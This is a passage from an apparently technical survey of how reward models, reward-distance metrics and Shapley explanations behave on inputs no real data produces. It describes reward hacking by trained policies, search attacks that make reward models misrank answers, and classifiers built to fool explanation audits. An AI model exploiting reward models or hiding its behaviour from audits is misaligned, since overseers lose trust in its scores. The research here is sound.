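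Here $t_\delta$ is a length that the noise rarely exceeds. It is 0.64 for 16 dimensions, a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The proof uses the fact that noise within this length moves the decoded vector by at most $L_g t_\delta$ and imperfect reconstruction adds at most $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$, so each synthetic vector is no farther from its original than the sum of the two. The first condition limits how much the score can change over that distance, and the factor of 2 allows for both scores in the pair changing in the wrong direction.

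The theorem doesn't establish what people would prefer at the synthetic points. Its inequality holds for any function that changes gradually enough, including one that only rewards length. Real pairs don't determine $r^*$ at those points either, because two nonlinear heads can agree on every real embedding and differ elsewhere, and the theorem applies to both.

It is also unclear whether the guarantee is useful in practice, because Tao and colleagues don't estimate $L_r$, $L_g$ or α. If all three were 1 and the reconstruction error were 0.91, the square root of the measured 0.83, the last term would be 3.1. The typical score gap between real preferred and rejected responses is only 2.86, so the theorem would not guarantee that the preferred vector scores higher. The measured error is also an average, while the theorem requires a maximum.

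Tao and colleagues trained a reward head on 100,000 real pairs and used it to score synthetic ones. The average gap shrank only from 2.86 to 2.64, and 93.9% of pairs kept their order. This shows that the scores from a head fitted to much more data would mostly match the inherited labels. But that head was also trained only on real responses, so its scores at the synthetic points are extrapolations.

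Nobody can read a synthetic vector, so the closest thing to a true preference for it is how people rate real responses with nearby embeddings. Label inheritance would be reasonable if real responses at a similar distance from the original were usually about as good. Tao and colleagues did not check this, which could be done by collecting such responses and asking annotators to rate them. The result isn't obvious, because replacing "Cyril Ramaphosa" with "Jacob Zuma" in a correct answer makes it wrong but may barely move its embedding.

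### A sample-size condition that points the wrong way

Theorem 2 is meant to show that synthetic pairs improve the reward head. It concerns the head's estimation error, which is the amount by which its loss on real pairs exceeds that of $r^*$. Let $N$ be the number of original pairs, $kN$ the size of the enlarged data set, and $D = d + \log(1/\delta)$, where $d$ is the dimension of the embeddings. The proof uses an upper bound on the error for each case:

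$$\text{original data: } C_1\sqrt{\frac{D}{N}} \qquad \text{enlarged data: } C_1\sqrt{\frac{D}{kN}} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,B_0 N^{-p}$$

More data shrink the square root, but synthetic data add a bias, which the proof assumes falls with $N$ at the same rate $p$ as the reconstruction error. As $k$ grows, the second bound divided by the first approaches

$$\frac{B_0}{C_1\sqrt{D}}\, N^{1/2 - p}$$

Synthetic data lower the bound only if this ratio is below 1. If $p$ is less than 1/2, the ratio grows with $N$, so the condition sets a maximum number of original pairs. The paper reverses the inequality and gives a minimum instead. From its estimates of $p \approx 0.26$, $C_1 \approx 0.24$ and $B_0 \approx 5.63$, it concludes that LENS helps with more than about 66 original pairs, but these numbers imply fewer than about 66. At the 1,000 pairs used in the main experiments, the ratio is 1.9, so synthetic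 data nearly double the bound.

Even with the inequality corrected, a smaller upper bound on the error would not prove that the error itself is smaller. For example, an error bounded by 5 may be 1, while an error bounded by 3 is 2. The proof also treats synthetic pairs as independent samples, although they are variations on the same $N$ originals.

The estimated constants look doubtful too. For 1,000 original pairs and $k = 2$, they imply that synthetic data raise the estimation error from 0.49 to 0.81, which is more than the total loss of a head that gives every response the same score (0.69). The evidence that LENS works is therefore experimental, and the theorem neither explains the improvement nor counts against it.

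### What best-of-16 leaves untested

Tao and colleagues used a LENS reward model to pick the best of 16 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the picks. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model in 61% of comparisons with a model trained on picks from a text-based reward model. They did not train a policy against a LENS reward model with reinforcement learning, and this was their nearest experiment to doing so.

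In both experiments, the reward model only had to choose among responses that an ordinary language model had already written. Best-of-16 sampling can shift the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of at most $\log 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.8. Reinforcement learning can shift it much further, and it searches for text that the reward model overrates. The synthetic vectors cluster around normal responses, so training on them teaches the head little about such text. It might even make the head overrate such text more, if the head learned to rely on an exaggerated difference between good and bad answers.

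The tests also measured quality with another reward model, called the gold reward model, rather than human raters. Some choices that scored better than the original model's were still poor. On a TL;DR post about housing rules, the model trained with LENS chose a summary that ended in the stray words "Stuff to do." The gold reward model gave it −0.8, against −2.3 for the original model's choice. LENS also computes its embeddings once, in advance, so it cannot adapt if the responses change during training, a limitation Tao and colleagues acknowledge.

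### Adversarial training on token embeddings

Adversarial training also uses points without text, but looks for those where the reward model does badly. Tamber and colleagues apply a simplified form of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method from image recognition, to token embeddings. For each preference pair, the procedure first adds a small random shift to the embeddings of all tokens, including those of the prompt. It computes how the loss changes as the embeddings move and takes one step in the direction that raises it. If the total shift now exceeds a length ε, the procedure shortens it to ε. Training then minimizes

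$$\mathcal{L}(E) + \mathcal{L}(E + \Delta)$$

where $E$ stands for the original embeddings, Δ for the shift and $\mathcal{L}$ for the usual preference loss. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 points more than the Zuma answer, which means a loss of 0.20. If the shift reduces the gap to 0.5, the second loss is 0.47, and most of the pressure on the network comes from the shifted pair.

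LENS assumes that the label survives the perturbation and uses this to obtain more data. PGD training makes the same assumption, but uses it to force the reward model to keep the two responses in the right order. The assumption is much safer for PGD, because the middle setting for ε was $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012, and it's hard to see how such a small shift could change the quality of an answer. With larger perturbations, LENS would train on wrong labels, while PGD would teach the reward model to ignore differences that matter. PGD starts at the token embeddings, so it trains the whole network, whereas LENS trains only the head.

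Tamber and colleagues compared PGD with training on altered text. They made small edits such as swapped letters and repeated words, replaced tokens with others that the gradient suggested would raise the score, or inserted an unrelated sentence. Each altered response incurred a penalty if it scored higher than the original. (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train on whole responses that an adversarial policy writes.)

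The robustness test used 100 prompts on which every reward model ranked the correct response above three rejected ones. A search then edited the rejected responses for up to 512 steps, trying 256 candidates at each step, until one scored higher than the correct response. The table shows how often this succeeded for a reward model with three billion parameters, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting failed searches as 512. For inserted sentences, it shows how often an irrelevant sentence raised the score of a correct response. Accuracy is the average over two benchmarks of human preferences and response quality.

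| Training | Small edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| PGD on embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Small edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% | 63.2% |
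| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| All four combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9% |

PGD made attacks with real text somewhat harder without reducing accuracy, so training on unrealizable points also helps on realizable ones. Training on altered text worked better. Even training with inserted sentences gave more protection against edits and swaps than PGD did. None of the methods gave much protection against swaps proposed by a language model, which produce fairly natural text.

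The small size of the PGD shifts probably explains much of the difference. Replacing a token moves its embedding to another row of the table, which is almost certainly much further than 0.00012. A larger ε didn't solve the problem. At four times the middle value, attacks with edits and swaps took only slightly more steps, inserted sentences raised the score 4.01% of the time, about twice as often as at the middle value, and accuracy fell to 62.8%. Tamber and colleagues did not attack their models with free vectors, such as the one that Tiwari and colleagues appended to mathematical solutions, so it's unknown whether PGD training protects against the kind of input it uses.

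### Training a policy against the hardened model

Unlike Tao and colleagues, Tamber and colleagues ran reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against reward models of the same size. One reward model was trained ordinarily, and the others were trained with all four adversarial methods combined. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts from two benchmarks.

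With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy from the hardened reward model won 46.3% of comparisons with the policy from the ordinary one, lost 42.6% and tied the rest. With the stronger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. On a scale from −2 to 2, its average advantage was 0.07 with the weaker penalty and 0.10 with the stronger one. These differences are small but statistically significant. The policies from hardened reward models also tended to drift less from the starting model, which is consistent with less reward hacking, though the experiment didn't measure hacking directly.

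Accuracy on fixed test pairs doesn't fully account for the improvement. A more strongly hardened reward model had a slightly higher loss on held-out pairs than the ordinary one (0.158 against 0.157), but its policies still won more comparisons than they lost. This suggests that robustness itself helps when a policy optimizes the score. It is unclear how much of that benefit comes from perturbed embeddings, because no run used PGD alone or left it out of the combination. Given the robustness results, most of the benefit may come from the altered text.

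In speech synthesis, one policy had a more direct way to exploit its reward model. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained the policy to read text aloud with a given emotion. The reward model is a classifier that recognizes emotions in speech, and the policy learns from its gradient. Under an ordinary reward model, the policy learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh consonants because they raised the score.

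They then retrained the reward model in three ways: softening its labels, shifting its internal embeddings in the direction that most increased the loss, and mixing segments of one recording into another. This mixing divides the label between the two recordings according to how much each contributes, whereas LENS keeps the original label.

Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 utterances from each policy on a scale from 1 to 5. The new reward model raised the average for emotional expression from 3.65 to 3.78 and for naturalness from 3.61 to 3.81, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly in both cases. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the shifted embeddings only on emotion recognition, where adding them raised accuracy from 52.7% to 54.8% on one data set but lowered it from 69.1% to 68.0% and from 82.3% to 81.7% on two others. They did not train a policy without the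 shifted embeddings, so it is unclear from the listeners' ratings whether the embeddings helped to stop the clicks.

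## Reward functions compared on impossible transitions

Researchers who train robots and simulated agents faced a similar problem before it arose for language models. Their reward functions usually score a transition, which consists of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. A neural network that has learned such a function will also score impossible transitions, such as one in which a robot vanishes from one room and appears in another. A well-known method for comparing two reward functions relies on scores of impossible transitions, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

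### How EPIC compares two rewards

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and measuring how well the policy does by the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this is slow and can mislead. A good reward looks bad if policy training fails, and the test can miss errors in a bad one. Suppose the user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The policy still goes to A, so the mistake shows only if A becomes unreachable. They propose Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two reward functions without training a policy.

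Such a comparison should ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. One of these is reward shaping, which adds a term to every transition:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here Φ gives each state a number, called its potential, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If Φ rises towards a goal, the agent earns extra reward for each step closer. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state and one that discounting shrinks towards zero, so the best policy stays the same.

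EPIC removes shaping by converting each reward function to a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s', A, S') - R(s, A, S') - \gamma R(S, A, S')\big]$$

$S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from one distribution, and $A$ is a random action. In a shaped reward, the average score for going from $s$ to a random state contains $-\Phi(s)$, so subtracting that average cancels the potential of $s$. The average also contains γ times the mean potential of $S'$, and subtracting it leaves this term in the result. The extra term is harmless only if it is the same for every $s$, so EPIC pairs $s$ with states from everywhere. If EPIC drew $S'$ only from the neighbours of $s$, the term would vary with $s$ and some shaping would remain.

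Most of these pairs may be impossible. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) note in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that a 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves.

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

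The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. EPIC computes the correlation over transitions drawn from a coverage distribution, which the user chooses.

### A corridor with three rooms

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C. At each step it stays where it is or moves to an adjacent room, so there are seven possible moves. Two reward functions both give 1 point for ending a step in C and 0 otherwise. They differ only on the impossible jump from A to C, for which the first gives 1 point and the second gives 4. With γ = 0.5 and all rooms equally likely in the averages, the canonical forms are:

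| Move | Reward under both | Canonical form, first | Canonical form, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −0.33 | −1.0 |
| A to B | 0 | −0.33 | −1.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −0.33 | −0.5 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| C to B | 0 | −0.33 | −0.5 |
| Stay in C | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The average score for leaving A is 1/3 under the first reward and 4/3 under the second. That difference enters the canonical form of every move that starts or ends in A. Over the seven possible moves, the correlation between the two canonical forms is 0.78, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.33. If the score for the jump grows without limit, the distance approaches 0.63.

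Yet every policy earns the same under both rewards because no policy can make the jump, just as a text policy cannot benefit from the scores of vectors that no text produces. Apart from a constant, the two canonical forms differ by a shaping term with Φ(A) = 1, so canonicalization, which should remove shaping, has added some. Leaving the jump out of the coverage distribution doesn't help, because the averages used in canonicalization still include it.

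### Scoring only what the environment allows

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object to EPIC because learned rewards are unreliable on impossible transitions. A home robot never teleports across a room during training, so the learned score for doing so is likely to be arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

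$$C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s', A, S'') - R(s, A, S') - \gamma R(S', A, S'')\big]$$

Now $S'$ is a state the agent can reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ is one it can reach from $s'$. The first two averages contain only possible transitions, but their leftovers vary with $s$ and $s'$. The last average cancels these leftovers by scoring moves from $S'$ to $S''$, which may be impossible. For the move from B to C in the corridor, $S'$ can be A and $S''$ can be C, which gives the impossible jump again. If all available moves are equally likely, the DARD distance between the two corridor rewards is 0.14, closer to the correct answer of 0 than EPIC's 0.33. In a larger environment, $S'$ and $S''$ lie near the original transition, so the errors should be smaller.

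Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers to a goal while avoiding moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. They measured how far several reward functions were from the true one, then trained a policy on each and recorded the policy's return, the total true reward per episode. They computed the distances below from transitions produced by random actions.

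| Reward function | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Arm: EPIC | Arm: DARD | Arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| The same, with noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Network fitted to the shaped reward | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Network fitted to it on shuffled transitions | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
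| Network fitted to preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

Noise on impossible transitions did not harm the policies but produced large EPIC distances, as in the corridor. On the arm task, EPIC also misranked the two normally trained networks, placing the preference network closer to the true reward than the network fitted to the shaped reward, although the preference network's policy earned less than half as much reward. DARD ranked them correctly on both tasks, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 barely indicate how much worse the second policy would be, and two networks per task are a small sample. The Bouncing Balls networks also received squared distances as inputs, which the researchers included because they cause problems on impossible transitions. The arm networks received the plain states, so the arm comparison is fairer.

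The network trained on shuffled transitions learned from states combined with random actions and next states, the same kind of impossible transition that EPIC uses, and its EPIC distances were small. The unreliable scores therefore come from a lack of training data on impossible transitions, and adding such data can fix them. This fix was possible because the true reward is a formula that applies to any transition, but nobody has such a formula for the synthetic embeddings in LENS.

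DARD works poorly when all transitions near a given one have almost the same reward, because subtracting their averages leaves mostly the network's noise. In a maze with short time steps, a fitted network had a DARD distance of 0.195 from the true reward but an EPIC distance of 0.015. Making the time steps five times longer reduced the DARD distance to 0.016.

### When the impossible becomes possible

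Gleave and colleagues score impossible transitions deliberately, because these "may become possible in a deployment environment" with different dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows an action. They prove a bound that holds under any dynamics. Let $G_A(\pi)$ be the return of policy π under reward $R_A$, and let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies for $R_A$ and $R_B$. Then

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1 - \gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

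The left side is the regret, the return lost by optimizing the wrong reward. $K$ is the largest ratio of how often either policy makes a transition to how often the coverage distribution includes it. If either policy makes a transition that the distribution leaves out, no finite $K$ exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

They also tested EPIC in a maze whose wall moved after reward learning. Two learned rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true one led to returns of −6.3 and −5.0 in the new maze, about as good as the −6.6 from the true reward. Two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, led to −22.7 and −29.0. EPIC predicted performance well in this test despite scoring impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues suggest that this happened because the true reward in this maze doesn't depend on the next state, so the learned reward networks tended not to depend on it either.

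Comparing rewards on impossible transitions is easiest to defend when someone has written the rewards down, since their values there are intentional. It is harder to defend for learned rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that, with some kinds of training data, a change of dynamics in enough states leaves the learned reward essentially unconstrained in the new environment. A large EPIC distance is then reasonable evidence that the reward may not transfer, but its exact value depends on arbitrary scores. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results that expert demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics resolve the ambiguity in the learned reward.

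### Choosing the test distribution

Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that broadly covers plausible transitions and puts little weight on impossible ones. In their maze, the best learned reward had a distance of 0.036 from the true reward on transitions from random actions. Shuffling those transitions raised the distance to 0.128, and drawing the states from a normal distribution raised it to 0.398.

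A distribution can also be too narrow. The researchers built a reward called Mirage that equals the true one except near a single spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random actions and 0.00005 on those from an expert, because neither policy visited the spot often. Yet a policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. The distance was large, at 0.397, only on transitions from a mixture of random and expert actions.

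Later work mostly restricts the test to what can happen. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, so the corridor rewards are at distance 0. One member of the family uses the canonical form

$$c(R)(s, a, s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s, a, S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ follows the real dynamics and $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted reward that a fixed policy π collects from $s$ onwards. Impossible transitions never enter the calculation. If the dynamics will change, one can use those of the new environment instead.

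On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, this distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. However, it requires estimating $V^\pi$ for every reward function, which adds noise in large environments. In a robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 when it should have been 0, though the ranking of the rewards was still sensible.

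Nyanhongo and colleagues build the averages from the sampled transitions without estimating $V^\pi$, and treat rewards for all other transitions as undefined. They add terms to cancel the shaping that remains, but two of these terms can still require transitions that the sample lacks. In a 20 × 20 grid that allowed only moves to adjacent cells, their method identified shaped copies of a reward much better than DARD or EPIC. EPIC did barely better than a baseline that did not try to remove shaping.

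Realistic transitions don't guarantee a useful distance, though. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) computed EPIC on transitions from competent policies and found almost no rank correlation between a reward's distance from the reference reward and the benchmark score it led to (−0.08 and +0.08 on two groups of tasks). This may be because a competent policy rarely visits the states where a policy in training needs guidance.

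### What carries over to language models

For a language model, an impossible transition would be adding "is" to "The color of the sky" and getting "Dolphin and shark." A reward model that scores finished responses takes one text, not a pair of states, so it can't score such transitions. It doesn't need EPIC's canonical form either. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a related result, that the EPIC distance equals the Pearson distance between the raw scores if the reward depends only on the next state.

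Preference data leave a constant undetermined in a reward model's scores for each prompt. Researchers can remove it by subtracting the average score of several real responses to that prompt, which lets them compare two reward models using only text. Adding vectors that no text produces would bring back the problem in the corridor example, where rewards that are equivalent for every policy appear to differ.

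The lesson of Mirage applies here because a test on ordinary answers can miss text that a policy will find, such as high-scoring gibberish. The test distribution should include such text even though it looks nothing like normal use.

EPIC's defence applies less well to embeddings that no text produces. Moving a wall changes which transitions a robot can make, but changing the users or prompts can't let a text policy submit a vector that belongs to no token. The system itself would have to change, for example by allowing the policy to output vectors. The defence would then apply in full, but it would be harder to say what the correct scores are. The true reward for a robot teleporting to its goal still makes sense because the robot has reached the goal, but nobody can judge an unreadable vector.

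## The dispute over explanations computed off the data manifold

Researchers often explain a model's output by removing parts of the input and seeing how the output changes. Most models can't read an input with parts missing, so researchers have to fill the gaps with something else, which may create an input that never occurs. No training data informed the model's output on such an input, as with the impossible transitions in EPIC. Researchers disagree about whether explanations should rely on these inputs. The dispute matters for reward models because several groups now turn explanations of a reward model's score into rewards for individual tokens.

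### Shapley values and the missing feature

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets the amount by which their arrival raises the earnings, averaged over all possible orders. To explain a model, one treats the $n$ features of an input as the team and lets $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Feature $i$ then receives

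$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The formula leaves open how to compute $v(S)$ when some features are missing. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, compare two answers. If $x_S$ stands for the features kept and $x'_{\bar S}$ for those filled in, they are

$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x' \mid x_S)}\big[f(x')\big]$$

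The off-manifold version replaces the removed features without regard to the features kept, using values from other data points or from a fixed baseline. The on-manifold version uses only values that occur together with the features kept. Many papers call the first version interventional and the second conditional.

Suppose a reward model reads just two features of an answer: $x_1$ is 1 if the answer cites a source, and $x_2$ is 1 if the answer is correct. In the data, the two features are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. The table shows three possible reward functions and their attributions for the answer (1, 1). The off-manifold column uses (0, 0) as the baseline.

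| Reward function | Score at (0, 0) | Score at (1, 1) | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (0, 1) | Off-manifold | On-manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $x_1 + 5x_1(1 - x_2)$ | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | (3.5, −2.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

For the third function, if the citation joins first, the score rises from 0 to 6, and correctness then lowers it to 1. If correctness joins first, it adds nothing, and the citation then adds 1. The average contribution is (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5 for the citation and (−5 + 0)/2 = −2.5 for correctness. On the manifold, the expected score is 0.5 when neither feature is known. Learning either feature reveals the other and raises the expected score to 1, so the first to join adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing.

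The attributions sum to 1 in the off-manifold column and 0.5 in the on-manifold column because the first start from the score of 0 at (0, 0) and the second from the average score of 0.5. Filling the gaps from randomly chosen data points instead of (0, 0) would halve every off-manifold attribution, but the three functions would still get different explanations. Their on-manifold explanations are the same because the functions give the same scores on all the data.

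### Mistaken and manipulated explanations

Frye and colleagues argue that explanations should be computed on the data manifold. When features depend on each other, the data satisfy equations such as $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. Adding a multiple of $x_1 - x_2$ to a function doesn't change its values on the data, but it can change the function's off-manifold explanation arbitrarily. They also point out that a neural network is not trained off the manifold and may behave erratically there.

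One experiment measured how often off-manifold explanations go wrong, using 10,000 synthetic data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all features were noisy readings of the same hidden number, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. A detector separated the two groups perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the first five features the five largest values. A quarter of the off-manifold explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level, and two thirds failed at the highest. On-manifold explanations failed far less often.

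Filling gaps with values from another data point mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which creates new outliers that the detector correctly flags. The explanations went wrong because they relied on these inputs, which had little to do with the question. This is a simpler account than that of Frye and colleagues, who blame uncontrolled model behaviour off the manifold.

The same weakness lets developers hide what a model does. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that base predictions about real people only on a sensitive feature such as race. A separate detector identifies the artificial inputs that explanation methods create, and the classifier uses harmless features for those inputs. The off-manifold explanation then attributes none of the prediction to race.

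Frye and colleagues produced a similar effect with census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, but the off-manifold value for sex dropped to zero after the further training. The on-manifold values were similar for both versions.

### Credit for features that a function ignores

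On-manifold explanations also have a problem, because they can credit a feature that the reward function doesn't use. In the example, they give correctness a credit of 0.25 under the reward function $x_1$, which doesn't use correctness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes the two sides. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum say that on-manifold values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland reply that off-manifold values rely on inputs that never occur and can greatly exaggerate the importance of correlated features.

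*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither off-manifold nor on-manifold values are right for every purpose. Off-manifold values are true to the model because they credit only features that the function uses, while on-manifold values are true to the data because they credit features for the information they carry. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives the example of gene expression in patients with blood cancer, where on-manifold values identified more of the genes that mattered.

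An experiment by Frye and colleagues supports this reading. They predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they had taken ecstasy. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. These gains matched the on-manifold values of a single model that used all ten. So on-manifold values show which features help predict the outcome, even if a particular model would work without them.

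Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, measured how often on-manifold values misrepresent the function itself. Their function returned $x_1$ and ignored $x_2$, and the two features had a correlation of 0.85. On-manifold values ranked $x_2$ as more important than $x_1$ for over 30% of data points, while off-manifold values never did.

### Two attempts at a compromise

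Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, fill the gaps from a fixed baseline $x'$ but multiply the model's output by the density of the data at the resulting input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

Inputs that never occur then have no effect on the explanation. They prove that this is the only definition that meets a list of conditions, one of which limits how much changes in rarely visited regions can affect the explanation. In the example of citations and correctness, this definition gives (0.25, 0.25) for all three functions.

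Yeh and colleagues also claim that on-manifold values can be manipulated. This seems to contradict Frye and colleagues because the two groups make different assumptions. Frye and colleagues compare models that agree wherever data occur, while Yeh and colleagues allow models to differ where data are rare. If the kept features form an unusual combination, the on-manifold average consists entirely of rare points. In a test on census data, Yeh and colleagues altered a biased model off the manifold while keeping over 99% of its test predictions. The importance assigned to sex fell sharply in the off-manifold values, sometimes becoming negative. It fell by more than half under both on-manifold methods, and only slightly under Yeh and colleagues' own method. For one of the on-manifold methods, however, they altered the auxiliary network that computes the explanation, not the model itself.

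Taufiq and colleagues object that this method explains the product of model and density, which can behave very differently from the model. If two independent features follow standard normal distributions and $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ and leaves a function of $x_2$ alone. The explanation then attributes everything to $x_2$, which $f$ ignores. Results from Yeh and colleagues on images fit this objection. They removed the pixels with the highest attribution values first and measured the average remaining output, so a lower number means a better explanation. Their method did best on output times density (0.207, against 0.270 for off-manifold values), but off-manifold values did best on the output itself (0.504 against 0.549).

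Reward models raise another difficulty because preference data determine their scores only up to an added constant. Suppose 80% of answers in the example are (1, 1) and 20% are (0, 0). Each feature then gets an attribution of 0.4, but adding 100 to every score raises each attribution to 30.4.

Taufiq and colleagues instead fill the gaps independently and discard any result outside a chosen region $Z$, which usually approximates the data manifold. In the example, their method gives the on-manifold answer if $Z$ contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the off-manifold answer if $Z$ contains all four inputs. Between these extremes, a larger $Z$ makes the explanation more faithful to the function but easier to manipulate.

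In their experiment with correlated features, this method ranked the ignored feature first for 4% of points. They then made the function depend strongly on $x_2$ outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. This method's share rose to about 10%, while the share for off-manifold values rose from zero to over half.

They also repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues on records of 6,172 criminal defendants. Their own method ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked the decoy features first. The other methods, including that of Yeh and colleagues, ranked decoys first more often than race. But this test used the same region $Z$ for the attack and the defence. A real attacker would keep the region secret, so the defence would have to estimate it.

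### Which side is right about reward models

The case for staying on the manifold is strongest when a model will only meet inputs like its training data. A reward model doesn't have that protection, because the policy searches for high scores wherever it can find them. Under the third function, a policy that learns to cite sources for wrong answers earns 6 points instead of 1. The off-manifold attribution of −2.5 for correctness hints at this problem, while the on-manifold explanation looks perfectly normal. (Scoring a wrong answer with a citation directly would show it more clearly than either.)

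If no text could produce the input (1, 0), however, no text policy could earn the 6 points, and an explanation that included them would be misleading. For someone worried about reward hacking, the inputs that matter are therefore those the policy can produce by writing text. These include some off the data manifold but exclude any that no text can produce.

Deleting or masking words stays inside this boundary. If "Cyril Ramaphosa" is missing from the answer about South Africa's president, the rest is still a string, though few people would write it. The reward model's score then reflects both the missing name and the broken sentence. An on-manifold method would use a language model to fill the gap. If only "Ramaphosa" is missing, the language model will almost always put it back after "Cyril", so the method gives the surname little credit of its own.

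Integrated gradients, another common explanation method, crosses the boundary. It moves all token embeddings $e$ in a straight line from a baseline $e'$, such as zero vectors, and adds up the effect of each token along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} R\big(e' + t(e - e')\big)\, dt$$

Integrated gradients produces attributions that sum to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's. It computes them from the reward model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline's embeddings to the text's. But nearly all points on that line lie between token embeddings, so the attributions depend on how the reward model behaves on inputs that no text produces.

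This can reverse an explanation completely. Suppose a response has two tokens, and at each position the vocabulary offers one token with embedding 0 and one with embedding 1. Compare these reward functions:

$$R_1 = x_1, \qquad R_2 = x_1 + 6x_1(1 - x_1)x_2$$

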